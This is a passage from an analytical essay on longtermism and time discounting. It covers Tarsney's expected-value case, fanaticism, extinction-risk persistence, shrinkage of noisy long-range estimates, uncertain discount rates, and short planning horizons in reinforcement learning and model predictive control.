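Nobody knows r, so Tarsney argues that a planner should average over the possible rates, which gives the low ones a lot of influence. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that humanity will settle the stars and, if it does, a 1 in 1,000 chance that r is as low as one in a million. If both were true, the grant would be worth 47 million times as much as the health programme. Multiplying by the one-in-a-million chance that both are true still leaves it worth 47 times as much. If we add a one-in-a-million chance that each star will power computers running vast numbers of happy minds, the ratio rises to about 160 billion. Tarsney concludes that longtermism passes his test for anyone who simply maximises expected value.

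He is uneasy about how it survives, because nearly all the value in the first of those calculations comes from a scenario in which humanity settles the stars, r is very low and this grant decides the outcome. The probability of all three is about 1 in 50 quintillion. A planner who ignores chances that small will fund the health programme.

Philosophers use the term "fanaticism" for giving up a certain, substantial good for a tiny chance of an enormous one. Greaves and MacAskill regard this as one of the most plausible ways for their argument to fail. They compare saving a thousand lives for certain with a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion. The gamble saves a thousand times more lives in expectation, but it will almost certainly save no one, and the thousand people will die.

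One of their replies is that the alternatives are also bad. Suppose someone with a sure benefit is offered a series of trades, each of which makes the chance of winning very slightly smaller and the prize much larger. Accepting every trade leads to a tiny chance of an enormous prize. Avoiding that outcome requires refusing, at some point, an arbitrarily large increase in the prize because of an arbitrarily small fall in the odds.

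They also deny that the probabilities are always tiny. They estimate that $1 billion of careful spending on AI safety has at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe, and nobody thinks it fanatical to wear a helmet against a one-in-a-million risk of death. For an individual who gives $10,000, the same estimate implies a chance of one in ten billion, and they admit that few if any ordinary decisions depend on odds that small. This second reply is more useful in practice because it could free large funders from the problem altogether, but it depends on the 1 in 100,000 estimate being sound.

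### Whether anyone can tell which way an action pushes

Tarsney's derivation of p makes it plausible that humanity could improve its chances if everyone tried, but it does not show that a particular grant would help. If the evidence does not settle the direction of the effect, as DiGiovanni argues it never does, p has no definite sign.

Greaves and MacAskill consider a version of this worry. People in the Middle Ages who wanted to improve the far future would probably not have thought of speeding up science, and might have tried to spread Christianity by force. We may be missing something just as important. Their answer is that planners can only act on what they know at the time, and can set aside some probability for possibilities nobody has thought of. That is reasonable, but planners still wouldn't know whether those possibilities favor the project. Greaves and MacAskill also say it is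 too pessimistic to insist that AI safety research is no more likely to succeed than to backfire. This seems a fair starting assumption, though they offer little evidence for it.

The case depends heavily on such judgments, as Greaves and MacAskill's own figures show. They estimate that $100 spent on bed nets saves 0.025 lives. On their most conservative estimate of the future, 10^14 more people, the same $100 saves 0.02 lives if spent on pandemic preparedness and 0.00003 if spent on finding the remaining large asteroids. Spent on AI safety, it does as much good as saving 100 lives. That last figure assumes that the chance of an AI catastrophe this century is 0.1% and that $1 billion would cut that chance by a hundredth, and they acknowledge that no hard quantitative evidence exists for such estimates. With 10^14 future people, then, asteroid detection has the best scientific support of the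 three but does far less good than bed nets, and only AI safety, where the estimate depends on opinion, does more. All three do more good than bed nets if the future holds 10^24 people, the estimate Greaves and MacAskill prefer.

They also argue that if no current project looks good enough, society could pay for research into better ones, or invest the money until one appears. To reject this, a sceptic must be nearly certain that nobody will ever find a worthwhile project. Such certainty is hard to justify, but someone who doubts that planners can ever recognise such a project will think it justified.

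A state might also last without staying better than its alternative. Tarsney considers a civilisation that survives for a very long time but wanders between good and bad governments, economies or moral codes, so that its survival has an expected value close to zero. He doubts that the good and the bad would balance almost exactly. But even with 51 good years for every 49 equally bad ones, v would be only a fiftieth of its value in a civilisation that was always good. In the Earth-bound case, the difference would have to last 50 times longer to make up for this.

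### If the risk of extinction stays high

Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* that a high risk of extinction weakens the case for giving priority to preventing it, even though people who give it priority often believe that the risk is high. If every century is dangerous, a humanity that survives this one will probably not last much longer, so there is less to gain by saving it. Suppose that each century of survival is equally valuable and that a project lowers this century's risk by a hundredth of a percentage point.

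| Risk of extinction | Average future if humanity survives this century | Average gain from the project |
|---|---|---|
| 20% in every century | 5 centuries | 18 days |
| 0.1% in every century | 1,000 centuries | 10 years |
| 20% this century, 0.01% in each later one | 10,000 centuries | 100 years |

The third row is an example of what philosophers call the time of perils, in which risk is high now but will soon fall to a very low level. Thorstad thinks this hypothesis is the best way to combine a high present risk with an enormous value for reducing it, but he finds it poorly supported. He concludes that reducing the risk may still be valuable, though perhaps not astronomically so. Tarsney gives a reason to share Thorstad's doubts. The dangers that worry people most today were mostly unimaginable a hundred years ago, so even if we overcome them, new technology may bring others.

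*Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* replies that a small chance of lasting safety is enough. If there is a 1% chance that the third row is correct and a 99% chance that the first is, the average gain is a little over a year, and the third row contributes about 20 times as much of it as the first. This answers Thorstad unless the chance of lasting safety is very low. In this example, lasting safety contributes more than the dangerous scenario if its chance is above about 1 in 2,000. The reply also brings back the problem of small probabilities, because the chance of lasting safety has to be multiplied by the chance that the project makes any difference.

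### Evidence that would settle the dispute

Better estimates of p could settle some comparisons even if r remained very uncertain. Tarsney cites a rough estimate by Benjamin Todd that $100 billion could cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point, which implies that a $1 million grant has a 1 in 10 million chance of preventing extinction. At that probability, the effect would have to last only about 17 years on average for the grant to be the better choice, even if humanity stayed on Earth and grew no richer, and the grant would meet that threshold at Rees's rate of risk. At Tarsney's cautious value of p, the effect would have to last 83 million years. Researchers could narrow the gap between these estimates of p by checking how often past projects to reduce a catastrophic risk actually lowered it, and how often they made it worse.

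The most useful evidence about r would show how fast new technologies create risks compared with how fast people learn to control them, and whether AI systems keep the same goals through many rounds of copying and upgrading. Historical studies of how long institutions and shocks last can help a little, but they cover centuries at most. If humanity is going to settle the stars, r deserves most of the attention because its fourth power appears in the formula. But even an r of zero would not give a planner a reason to choose a project if nobody can tell whether it makes the better state more or less likely.

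## The case for shrinking uncertain estimates, and the discount curve it implies

Planners often have at least a poor estimate of an action's distant effects. Ignoring the estimate wastes whatever information it contains, but taking it at face value ignores its uncertainty. The statistical view is that planners should shrink it instead. *Myopia and Discounting* (Gabaix and Laibson, 2022) derives how far a person with no pure time preference should shrink estimates at each delay, and the as-if discounting that results.

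### How far to trust an estimate

Let u be the true value of a benefit that arrives after t years. The planner cannot observe u, but can imagine or calculate the outcome and so produce an estimate, which statisticians call a signal:

s = u + noise

The noise has mean zero, is independent of u, and has a variance N(t) that grows with the delay. The planner also knows roughly what benefits of this kind are usually worth, and we represent this knowledge as a normal prior distribution with mean μ and variance V.

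The best combined estimate is an average of s and μ, with each weighted by its precision (1 divided by its variance). The weight on the signal is therefore

D(t) = (1/N(t)) ÷ (1/N(t) + 1/V) = 1 / (1 + N(t)/V)

and the planner's final estimate is μ + D(t) × (s − μ). To see why, imagine a grant-maker with estimates for a thousand projects. The estimates vary partly because the projects differ (V) and partly because of errors (N). D is the share of the variation that comes from real differences. If D is 0.5, a project whose estimate is 100 above the average is probably only about 50 above it.

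When μ is zero, the planner multiplies the estimate by D(t). Since the errors average out, people who face the same true benefit u will value it on average at D(t) × u, as if they were discounting it. Gabaix and Laibson prove that a social scientist who fitted a standard model of time preference to these people's choices would infer that their discount function is D(t), even though none of them discounts anything.

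The shape of the curve depends on how the noise grows. If its variance grows in proportion to time, as the forecast error of a random walk does, then

D(t) = 1 / (1 + αt)

where α is the noise variance added each year divided by the prior variance. This curve is a hyperbola, and the discount rate it implies, α/(1 + αt), falls with the delay. With α = 0.1, the rate is 10% a year at the start, 5% after ten years and 0.9% after a hundred. The rate declines whenever the noise variance grows at a steady or slowing pace.

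A falling discount rate can make planners change their minds. Suppose α is 0.1 and the choice is between a benefit truly worth 100 and one truly worth 150 that arrives ten years later. When the first is 30 years away, planners value the two at 25 and 30 on average and prefer the later one. When the first is available immediately, they value the two at 100 and 75 on average and choose the first. Economists often interpret such a reversal as weakness of will, which a person might pay to guard against by committing in advance. A patient planner in this model would not pay to commit, because the change of mind comes from better information about the nearer benefit.

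Gabaix and Laibson stress that discounting of this kind has no normative force, because it would vanish if people were fully informed about the future. The planner is right to shrink noisy estimates, but D(t) measures how much the planner knows. A benefit of 1,000 that will certainly arrive in a century has no noise, so it keeps its full value. A government that saw people discounting in this way would have a reason to help them foresee consequences, but no reason to copy their discount rate if its own forecasts were better.

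### One choice under three kinds of noise

Suppose option A has an estimated benefit of 100 in year 1, option B has an estimated benefit of 1,000 in year 100, and the prior mean is zero. The noise ratio in the table is the noise variance divided by the prior variance, N(t)/V.

| How the noise ratio grows | Ratio in year 100 | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 0.1 every year | 10 | 91 | 91 |
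| From 0.1 at the start, by 10% a year (continuously compounded) | 2,203 | 90 | 0.5 |
| From 0.1 in year 1, levelling off at 1 | 1 | 91 | 500 |

A's value hardly changes, while B's varies a thousandfold. The planner can therefore learn almost nothing about B from evidence on how noisy one-year estimates are. The planner has to know how the noise grows over the following decades, which is much harder to measure.

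In the first row, the planner is indifferent between the two options. A pure time preference of about 2.3% a year would also make them equal, so we can't tell from a single choice which explanation is correct. But if better forecasting halved α, B would be worth 167 and A would be worth 95. A planner with a pure time preference would still be indifferent.

Duncan Webb applied the same idea to charity in 2021, in a model that Rethink Priorities' *Uncertainty over time and Bayesian updating* later fitted to forecasts of the results of development trials up to 20 years ahead. Webb's donor is perfectly patient and has an estimate of a project's benefit in every future year. The donor multiplies each year's estimate by D(t) and adds up the results. With linear noise and a constant estimated benefit of s a year from year a to year b, the total is

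(s/α) × ln[(1 + αb) / (1 + αa)]

Suppose we estimate that one project will yield 100 a year for the first 50 years and another will yield 50 a year from year 200 to year 1,000. At face value, the first is worth 5,000 and the second 40,000. With α = 0.1, the first shrinks to about 1,790 and the second to about 785. The second is worth more only if α is below about 0.021.

The second project can still beat the near-term one when noise grows linearly with time, because the logarithm in the formula grows slowly but without limit. With α still at 0.1, the second project would catch up if its estimated benefits continued until about the year 7,550, and would overtake the first if they lasted longer. But if the noise grows faster than linearly, with a ratio of 0.1 × t^1.5, the second project is worth at most 71 even if its benefits are expected to last forever, while the first is worth about 840.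 The growth rate of the noise therefore matters a great deal to a donor who expects very long-lasting benefits.

### Where the curve depends on its assumptions

The prior mean need not be zero. Rethink Priorities defend zero for a randomly chosen project, because most social programmes do not work, but think the mean should be higher for projects already selected for their promise. If projects like B typically deliver 200, the planner should value B at 200 + (1,000 − 200)/11, or about 273, instead of 91. The far future would then keep a good deal of its value because of the planner's prior. A planner who thinks such projects usually backfire would use a negative mean, and could reject B despite the favourable estimate.

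Shrinkage corrects for noise but not for bias, which needs a separate correction. If enthusiasts make most long-range estimates and inflate them by half, the planner should first cut B from 1,000 to 667 and then shrink it to 61. In the trials that Rethink Priorities used, the forecasts were too low on average. The researchers could correct them because they knew the outcomes, but nobody can do this for effects a century away.

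A planner can also shrink the same estimate twice, because many estimates of distant effects come from experts who have already allowed for their own ignorance. If an expert has shrunk B from 1,000 to 91 and a cautious donor divides by 11 again, B falls to about 8 and A looks far better than it should. Rethink Priorities suggest giving less weight to an estimate that already draws on one's prior beliefs, to avoid counting them twice. That seems mistaken in this case. If the expert started from the same prior and did the arithmetic correctly, the donor should accept the 91.

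The most important objection is that the model holds the prior variance constant over time. D(t) depends on the ratio of noise to prior variance, so if both grow at the same rate, D(t) does not fall. This can easily happen, for example when an economic reform adds a fixed amount to national income each year, so that its effect after t years is t times that amount. Any error in estimating the yearly amount is also multiplied by t. The differences between good and bad reforms therefore grow as fast as the errors, and the estimate for year 100 deserves as much trust as the estimate for year 1. If the noise ratio stays at 0.1, B is worth 909, ten times as much as A.

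The objection works only if the estimate tracks the growing differences. The accidental effects that Greaves describes, such as changing which children are born, also make the true effects of actions differ more over time, but an estimate of lives saved by bed nets contains no information about them. They increase the variance of the outcome without giving the planner more reason to trust the estimate. And if large effects tend to fade, as Thorstad argues, the prior variance falls with time. If it falls to a tenth of its initial value by year 100 while the noise grows linearly, B is worth only about 10.

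The noise ratio is most likely to level off for projects that aim at a persistent state, such as humanity's survival. It may be very hard to judge whether a grant makes extinction less likely, but a planner who has allowed for that doubt need not add much more for each further century that humanity survives. Rethink Priorities acknowledges that a model like Tarsney's may suit such projects better, though its parameters are much harder to estimate.

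Error that levels off can also be a bad sign. A weather simulation run months ahead produces realistic weather unrelated to the weather that actually arrives, and its error variance stops growing at about twice the natural variance of the weather. A planner who treated that error as ordinary noise would calculate a ratio of 2 and give the simulation a weight of one third, when the right weight is zero. The weighting formula applies only when the signal is the truth plus noise, and the simulation no longer contains any of the truth. Where past outcomes exist, checking how much they rose or fell with the estimates is safer than looking only at the size of the errors.

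The formula also uses normal curves for true benefits and errors because they are convenient. With these curves, every estimate for a given year shrinks by the same proportion, whether it is ten lives or ten trillion. Huge estimates should shrink less than this if true benefits are occasionally enormous and errors are always modest, but more if errors are occasionally enormous because someone used the wrong model or misplaced a decimal point. In the far future, both benefits and errors are probably enormous on occasion, so the right correction could be very different from 1/(1 + αt).

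### Harms shrink as well as benefits

Shrinkage moves an estimate towards the prior mean from either side. Gabaix and Laibson give the example of a driver who sees a pothole in the distance. Swerving means a loss of 2, and hitting this pothole would do damage of 4. Most potholes are small, with average damage of 1 and a variance of 1, and the noise variance at this distance is 9. D, the weight on what the driver sees, is therefore 1/10, and on average drivers in this position estimate the damage at 1 + (4 − 1)/10 = 1.3. A driver with that estimate stays on course, because 1.3 is less than 2, and loses 4 instead of 2. The driver cared fully about the damage and made a reasonable decision given what was visible.

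A discount factor of 1/10 on the true damage would have given 0.4, so the two explanations give different results. The difference is clearer when the prior mean has the opposite sign to the outcome. With a prior mean of +1, α = 0.1 and a coming event whose true value is −1, the average estimate rises as the event gets further away, reaches zero at ten years and is positive beyond that, so people look forward to something that will hurt them. A mild benefit truly worth 0.5 also looks better with distance, at 0.75 when it is ten years off. An ordinary discount function can make a future harm look smaller, but it cannot make a harm look like a benefit or make a benefit look larger.

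Planners therefore need to take as much care with warnings as with promises. A planner who shrinks a noisy forecast of disaster towards a reassuring prior will sometimes fail to act in time, even if their reasoning is sound. If investigating further would take little time or money and the harm would be irreversible, it is usually sensible to investigate before deciding, since the estimate is low only because of the noise.

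### Evidence that people discount for noise

Several findings suggest that part of ordinary impatience comes from poor foresight. In research that Gabaix and Laibson cite, monkeys choosing between abstract rewards on a computer appeared to discount at 10% *per second*, but the same monkeys showed very little discounting when the task resembled foraging. Older workers who were told how delaying retirement would raise their pensions were four percentage points more likely to be working a year later. A fixed taste for earlier rewards would not explain either result.

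In *Rationally inattentive intertemporal choice*, Gershman and Bhui (2020) tested a more specific version of the theory. They assume that people can reduce the noise by thinking harder, and that they do so when more is at stake. In their model the discount rate is inversely proportional to the size of the reward, which would explain why people are more patient about large sums than small ones. A less obvious prediction is that choices about large sums should also be less erratic.

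They first looked at data from 1,382 people, some of whom had to justify their choices. Having to justify choices made people more patient and their discount rates less variable. Both effects were smaller for large rewards, as one would expect if people were already thinking hard about those. They then tested their model against several rivals on the choices of 1,284 other people, and theirs fitted best by a wide margin. In their own experiment with 221 people, they changed how widely the rewards varied. Patience and erratic choice changed as predicted, but a conventional hyperbolic model with more adjustable parameters fitted the data best. These results are reasonable support for the idea that noise and impatience are linked, and weaker support for their particular formula.

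Another experiment suggests that the noise may have little to do with the future. Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2025), in *Complexity and Time*, gave people tasks that required similar calculations but involved no delay in payment. The hyperbolic pattern appeared almost unchanged. It was stronger in people who were inconsistent or unsure of their answers, and it increased when the problems were made more complex. The researchers conclude that complexity would make people choose hyperbolically even if their true discount functions were exponential. This counts against reading the pattern as a pure taste for the present or as evidence of how fast foresight decays. It may instead arise because people find it hard to work out what a delayed payment is worth.

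In Enke and Graeber's *Cognitive Uncertainty in Intertemporal Choice*, people who were nervous about making mistakes were twice as likely to follow expert advice to be more patient, as we would expect if their impatience came from uncertainty. But all of these experiments concern personal rewards, so we can't use them to set α for the effects of a policy a century from now.

### Averaging over uncertain rates

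A declining discount rate can also arise without any noise in the estimates, if the planner does not know which fixed rate is correct. Weitzman (1998), in *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*, was concerned with the return on capital, which economists use to convert future money into present money. His point was that a planner should average the discount *factors* (the weights on future benefits) and not the rates. If the rate is r₁ with probability p₁, r₂ with probability p₂ and so on, the average weight after t years is

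A(t) = p₁e^(−r₁t) + p₂e^(−r₂t) + …

The rate at which A(t) falls is an average of the possible rates, each weighted by pe^(−rt). The weights on high rates shrink fastest, so as t grows, the implied rate falls towards the lowest rate that has any probability. The table assumes that 1% and 5% are equally likely.

| Years ahead | Average weight | Implied rate at that date | Weight at a fixed 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
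| 0 | 1 | 3.0% | 1 |
| 50 | 0.34 | 1.5% | 0.22 |
| 100 | 0.19 | 1.1% | 0.05 |
| 200 | 0.07 | 1.0% | 0.002 |

Averaging the two rates and using 3% would undervalue a benefit in 200 years by a factor of 27. Low values of r had a large influence on Tarsney's calculation for the same reason.

A well-known puzzle is that this argument's conclusion reverses if one asks what a dollar invested now will be worth in year 100, instead of what a dollar in year 100 is worth now. High rates dominate the average of those future values, so the implied rate rises with time towards the highest possible value. In the example, a dollar in a century would be worth about 1.3 cents today instead of 19. Gollier and Weitzman (2009), in *How Should the Distant Future be Discounted When Discount Rates are Uncertain?*, showed that the two methods agree once people plan their consumption optimally and the probabilities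 are adjusted for risk. The long-run rate still declines towards its lowest possible value under those conditions.

The decline also requires lasting uncertainty about future rates. If rates wander but always return to a known average, the high and low periods even out and the argument eventually fails, as Weitzman accepts. *Discounting the Distant Future* (2000) used two centuries of US interest rates to estimate the size of the effect and found the same condition. Governments have taken the argument seriously, and Britain and France already had declining schedules when Freeman, Groom and Pizer asked whether the United States should adopt one.

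The biologist Peter Sozou published a similar argument in 1998 about hazards. Suppose a reward disappears at a constant rate λ, but nobody knows λ. Story, Moutoussis and Dolan (2016), in *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders*, set out the calculation. If the probability of each possible λ follows an exponential curve with mean k, the chance that the reward survives to time t is

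∫ (1/k)e^(−λ/k) × e^(−λt) dλ = 1 / (1 + kt)

This is exactly the curve that linear noise produces. If the hazard were known to be 10% a year, B's 1,000 in year 100 would be worth about 0.05. If 10% is the average of this range of possibilities, B is worth 91, because a reward that has lasted a century probably faces a low hazard. After a hundred years of survival, the expected hazard is 0.9% a year. People may reason somewhat like this. *A hyperbolic decay of subjective probability of obtaining delayed rewards* tested Sozou's hypothesis by examining how likely people think a delayed reward is to arrive. Story and colleagues report that this probability falls hyperbolically, and that people for whom it falls faster also discount more.

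One way to separate hazard from noise is to ask people how likely a reward is to arrive. Another is to observe how their patience changes with experience. A lender who learns more about a borrower may come to trust the borrower more or less, so learning can raise or lower discounting for hazard. Learning also reduces noise, which should usually make people more patient.

A fixed exponential rate is right for hazard discounting when the hazard is constant and known. It is right for noise only if the noise ratio is exactly e^(rt) − 1. For a rate of 2% a year, the ratio would have to be 0.02 after one year, 6.4 after a century and about 22,000 after five centuries. Gabaix and Laibson call the assumptions behind this "heroic". Errors in chaotic systems grow exponentially at first, but stop once they are as large as the system's natural range. A fixed rate may still be a convenient approximation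 over short spans, as it is for designers of reinforcement-learning agents who lower γ to cope with noisy estimates.

A planner who faces both a known hazard and noisy estimates should multiply the two weights. With linear noise at α = 0.1 and a hazard of 1% a year, A is worth 90 and B about 33, provided the original estimate of 1,000 did not already include the hazard.

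## The case for short plans in the service of distant goals

Besides shrinking its long-range estimates, a planner can respond to decaying predictability by making fewer of them, which it does by shortening its planning horizon while keeping its objective horizon the same. Proposals to shorten the objective horizon of AI agents for safety reasons are different, because they change the goal itself. Much of the evidence on shorter planning horizons comes from reinforcement learning, where researchers can set the two horizons separately and measure the results.

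### Planning with a lower discount factor than the true one

*The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) distinguishes two discount factors. The evaluation γ is part of the problem and defines how well the agent has done. The planning γ is a setting of the algorithm that chooses the agent's actions, and the designer can lower it. The agent estimates the results of each action from a limited number of trials, then acts as if those estimates were exact. If they were exact, the only possible benefit of a lower planning γ would be shorter computing time, but when they are imperfect, it can increase the agent's reward as measured by the evaluation γ.

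The reason is similar to overfitting in statistics, where a flexible formula fits chance patterns in a small sample. At a planning γ of 0, the agent takes whichever action gives the largest immediate reward, so errors about where actions lead make no difference, and only one policy (a rule for what to do in each situation) can come out best. As γ rises, more policies could come out best, depending on the estimates of where actions lead, and errors in those estimates are more likely to make a bad policy look good.

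Jiang and colleagues prove an upper limit on the agent's loss, meaning the value it gives up compared with the best policy. With probability at least 1 − δ, the loss is no more than

(γₑ − γ)R / [(1 − γₑ)(1 − γ)] + [2R / (1 − γ)²] × √[ln(2SAΠ/δ) / 2n]

Here γₑ is the discount factor used for evaluation, γ is the one used for planning, and R is the largest possible reward per step. S is the number of situations, A the number of actions, Π the number of policies that could be optimal, and n the number of times the agent has tried each action in each situation. The first term is the bias from planning over too short a horizon, which disappears when the two discount factors are equal. The second is the estimation error from planning over too long a horizon, which grows with γ and shrinks with more data.

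Suppose the true γ is 0.99 and the largest reward is 1, so no policy can be worth more than 100. Planning with a γ of 0.9 makes the first term 0.09/(0.01 × 0.1) = 90, but it reduces the multiplier in the second term from 20,000 to 200. The table gives the total limit for a problem with ten situations and two actions, at 95% confidence and with Π at its maximum of 1,024.

| Planning γ | First term alone | Limit with 10,000 trials of each action | With 100,000 | With 1,000,000 |
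|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 98 | 98 | 98 | 98 |
| 0.9 | 90 | 95 | 92 | 91 |
| 0.95 | 80 | 101 | 87 | 82 |
| 0.99 | 0 | 522 | 165 | 52 |

As the data increase, the planning γ with the lowest limit moves from 0.9 to 0.95 and then to 0.99. But the limits are too high to be much use. No agent can lose more than 100, so a limit above that is uninformative, and even with a million trials of each action the lowest limit is 52. The formula has to cover the worst problem anyone could construct, so we need experiments to measure how much a lower γ helps in ordinary problems.

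Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random problems of this size, again with a true γ of 0.99. Their agents learned from between 5 and 50 sequences of ten random actions. The best planning γ rose with more data, but its average stayed between 0.4 and 0.65. This gives an effective horizon of less than three steps, while the true horizon was 100. They found the same pattern in a larger problem where the agent had an accurate model but could search only part of it. An intermediate search depth earned the most reward, and the best depth increased as the agent simulated more sequences.

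These random problems probably overstate how well short horizons work in general. Each action leads to one of five situations chosen at random from the ten, so most effects fade within a few steps and an agent loses little by ignoring later ones. In *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, a follow-up on agents with accurate models, Jiang, Singh and Tewari identify features of the rewards and of the transitions between situations that limit how much reward an agent can lose by planning over a short horizon.

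Lowering γ is also closely related to shrinkage. Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020), in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, study a common way of learning how valuable each situation is. They prove that lowering γ has the same effect, apart from some rescaling, as keeping the true γ and adding a penalty on the square of each value estimate. When γ is lowered from 0.99 to 0.9, the penalty is 0.05 times the square. It pulls every estimate towards zero, as shrinkage with a prior mean of zero does. But this shrinkage is crude, because the penalty is weakest for situations the agent has rarely visited, where the estimates are noisiest.

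In 1,000 small grid worlds, Amit and colleagues found that a lower γ helped most when data were scarce, when the data covered all situations evenly, and when the agent moved slowly between parts of the grid. A standard penalty on the size of the model's parameters helped about as much. They then trained simulated robots on at most 200,000 steps of experience and scored them on total undiscounted reward. A γ of about 0.99 was best with 200,000 steps, and lower values were generally better with less experience, though results varied widely between robots. These findings don't justify caring less about later rewards, because the lower γ was a way of dealing with limited data.

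### How errors compound in a simulated future

Many agents plan with a world model, a learned simulator that predicts the next state of the world from the present state and an action. To look further ahead, the agent feeds each prediction back in as the starting point for the next. Researchers call such a simulated sequence a rollout. Suppose each step adds a new error ε and multiplies the existing error by L. After H steps the error is

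ε × (L^H − 1) / (L − 1)

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an approximate version of this formula. If ε is 1% and L is 1.2, the error is 7% after five steps and 187% after twenty. If L is 0.8, old errors shrink with each step and the total never exceeds 5%. How far ahead a model can usefully simulate therefore depends on the system as well as on the model's one-step accuracy.

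Planning makes the problem worse. An agent that searches for the sequence of actions with the highest predicted reward tends to find sequences whose reward the model overestimates. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) reviews several remedies and concludes that none eliminates the problem.

The usual response is to keep rollouts short. Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, trained simulated robots on tasks lasting 1,000 steps. Their algorithm started many short rollouts from states the robot had actually visited, rather than simulating whole tasks, and the robot learned from these as well as from real experience. For a one-legged hopping robot, the best schedule lengthened the rollouts from 1 step to 15 during training, though single-step rollouts kept much of the benefit. Rollouts of 200 steps gave worse results even though the model was accurate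 enough to produce them, and rollouts of 500 steps were too inaccurate to be useful. With the short-rollout algorithm, a four-legged robot did as well after 300,000 real steps as it did after 3 million with a leading method that used no model. Janner and colleagues judged all the robots on the full-length task.

An agent can plan further ahead where its model is more accurate. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error* (2019) describes an agent that learns how large its model's errors are around each state and adjusts its horizon to match. An agent can also plan in larger steps. *World Models* (2026), a survey, describes a system with a high-level part that chooses subgoals and a low-level part that chooses movements. The high-level plan can cover a long time in a few steps, so errors compound over fewer steps. The system found its way through three-dimensional mazes that single-level models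 could not solve.

Forecasting in short steps can still be more accurate, even though errors compound. *To See Far, Look Close* (Ma, Mu et al., 2026) compared two ways of forecasting series such as electricity use, traffic and exchange rates. Some models learned to predict a long span all at once, while others learned to predict a short block and then repeatedly used their own output as input. The second method was significantly more accurate. Ma and colleagues think this is because errors about the distant part of a long span dominate the training, so the model never learns the short-term behaviour properly.

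### Acting, observing and planning again

Engineers combine short plans with distant goals through receding-horizon control, also known as model predictive control:

1. From the present state, simulate many possible sequences of actions for H steps.
2. Score each sequence by its predicted rewards plus an estimated value for the state it ends in.
3. Carry out only the first action or first few actions of the best sequence.
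4. Observe what happened and start again.

The score in the second step is

r₀ + γr₁ + … + γ^(H−1)r_(H−1) + γ^H V(s_H)

where s_H is the state at the end of the simulation and V is an estimate of everything that state will lead to. The γ here can be the true one, so the agent gives later rewards their full weight. If V were exact, simulating a single step would be enough. Observing the real outcome also removes the errors that have built up, so the agent never has to rely on a prediction more than H steps old.

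Robot experiments show that short plans depend heavily on the end-state score. In *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026) tested a simulated robot arm on sixteen tasks that take an expert between 16 and 53 steps. The planner scored each rollout by how close its end state was to an image of the finished task. With five-step rollouts, this score reliably identified good actions only when the target was five to ten steps away.

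| How the arm planned | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| 5-step rollouts, without observing the results | 23% |
| 5-step rollouts, replanning after every step | 30% |
| 30-step rollouts, without observing the results | 36% |
| 30-step rollouts, replanning after every step | 52% |
| 5-step rollouts, replanning, with subgoals 5 steps ahead | 76% |

The 30-step rollouts in the table needed six times as much computation as the five-step planner. Given the same computation, they still completed 47% of tasks with replanning. This goes against the usual advice to keep rollouts short.

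The weakness was in how plans were scored, not in the predictions. A predictor 81 times larger did not extend the range. When the researchers replaced the learned model with a perfect simulator and kept five-step rollouts, success still fell from 92% to 41% as the target moved from five to twenty steps away. An arm may have to move its gripper away from an object before grasping it, and a score based on closeness to the goal gets worse when it does. Nearby subgoals solved most of the problem, but they came from an expert's recording of the whole task, so the short plans worked best when someone had already looked further ahead.

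Alrasheed and colleagues also combined the world model with a system that turns camera images and written instructions into robot actions. At each step, that system proposed eight action sequences and the world model chose one, again using subgoals. Success rose from 65% to 77%. On tasks with new objects or movements, the system almost always failed with or without the world model, because the proposals were bad and choosing among them did not help.

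### Which forecasts a strategist needs

Governments and firms can also revise their plans as they learn more. Millner and Heyen (2018), in *Prediction*, ask how valuable long-range accuracy is to a planner who can do this. In each period, their planner sets a level, such as a tax rate or an amount of flood protection, and loses half the square of the gap between that level and the level conditions turn out to require. Changing the level adds a loss of α/2 times the square of the change, so one large adjustment adds more than several small ones that total the same amount. The planner receives new forecasts for all future periods in each period.

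The best policy is to move to a weighted average of the present level and the levels the planner expects to need in each period from now on. The weight on each expected level is a constant fraction of the weight on the one before. Suppose α is 3, which is high enough that the planner follows only about a tenth of the variation in conditions, and a loss one period later counts for 95% as much. That fraction is then 0.55, and expectations for more than ten periods ahead get about 0.1% of the weight on all expectations. Impatience has little to do with this, since the fraction rises only to 0.57 as the discount rate approaches zero. The planner can mostly ignore distant conditions because there will be time to adjust to them later.

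Millner and Heyen then suppose that the planner has a fixed total amount of forecast accuracy to divide between near and distant periods. In their main examples, the planner puts most of it into forecasts one to four periods ahead and very little into forecasts beyond ten, even when adjustment is very costly and the distant future is very uncertain. Good short-range forecasts let the planner correct long-range mistakes as the date approaches. Ignoring these corrections can make a small improvement in long-range forecasts look more valuable than the same improvement in short-range ones, because there is more long-range uncertainty to remove. Millner and Heyen think policymakers often make this mistake when they take long-run uncertainty as proof that they need long-run predictions.

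A "period" in this model is the time between forecast updates, which might be a day for weather or three months for inflation, so the result does not set a limit of ten years or any other length of time. The model also assumes that the planner can always adjust, though at some loss. The American Economic Association's *Flexible decision-making and short-term forecasts* (2021), a summary of the research, contrasts this with a farmer who chooses a crop at the start of the season, can't change it when the weather turns out badly, and so needs a forecast for the whole season.

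Two further assumptions limit how well the model applies to very large decisions. The first is that a mistake of a given size does the same harm whatever the conditions, so no condition is disastrous in itself. The second is that the planner's choices do not affect the conditions. Millner and Heyen think the model suits a town adapting to climate change, but not the world deciding how much greenhouse gas to emit.

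### Keeping options open

When a choice is hard to reverse, replanning is most valuable before the choice is made. Suppose a town is considering a reservoir that would permanently flood a valley. The reservoir is worth 100 if demand for water grows and −80 if it doesn't, and the two are equally likely. Building now has an expected value of 10. In five years the town will know whether demand has grown, but the delay would reduce the value of a successful reservoir to 90. If the town waits and builds only if demand has grown, the expected value is 0.5 × 90 = 45. Keeping the option open is therefore worth 35 more than building now.

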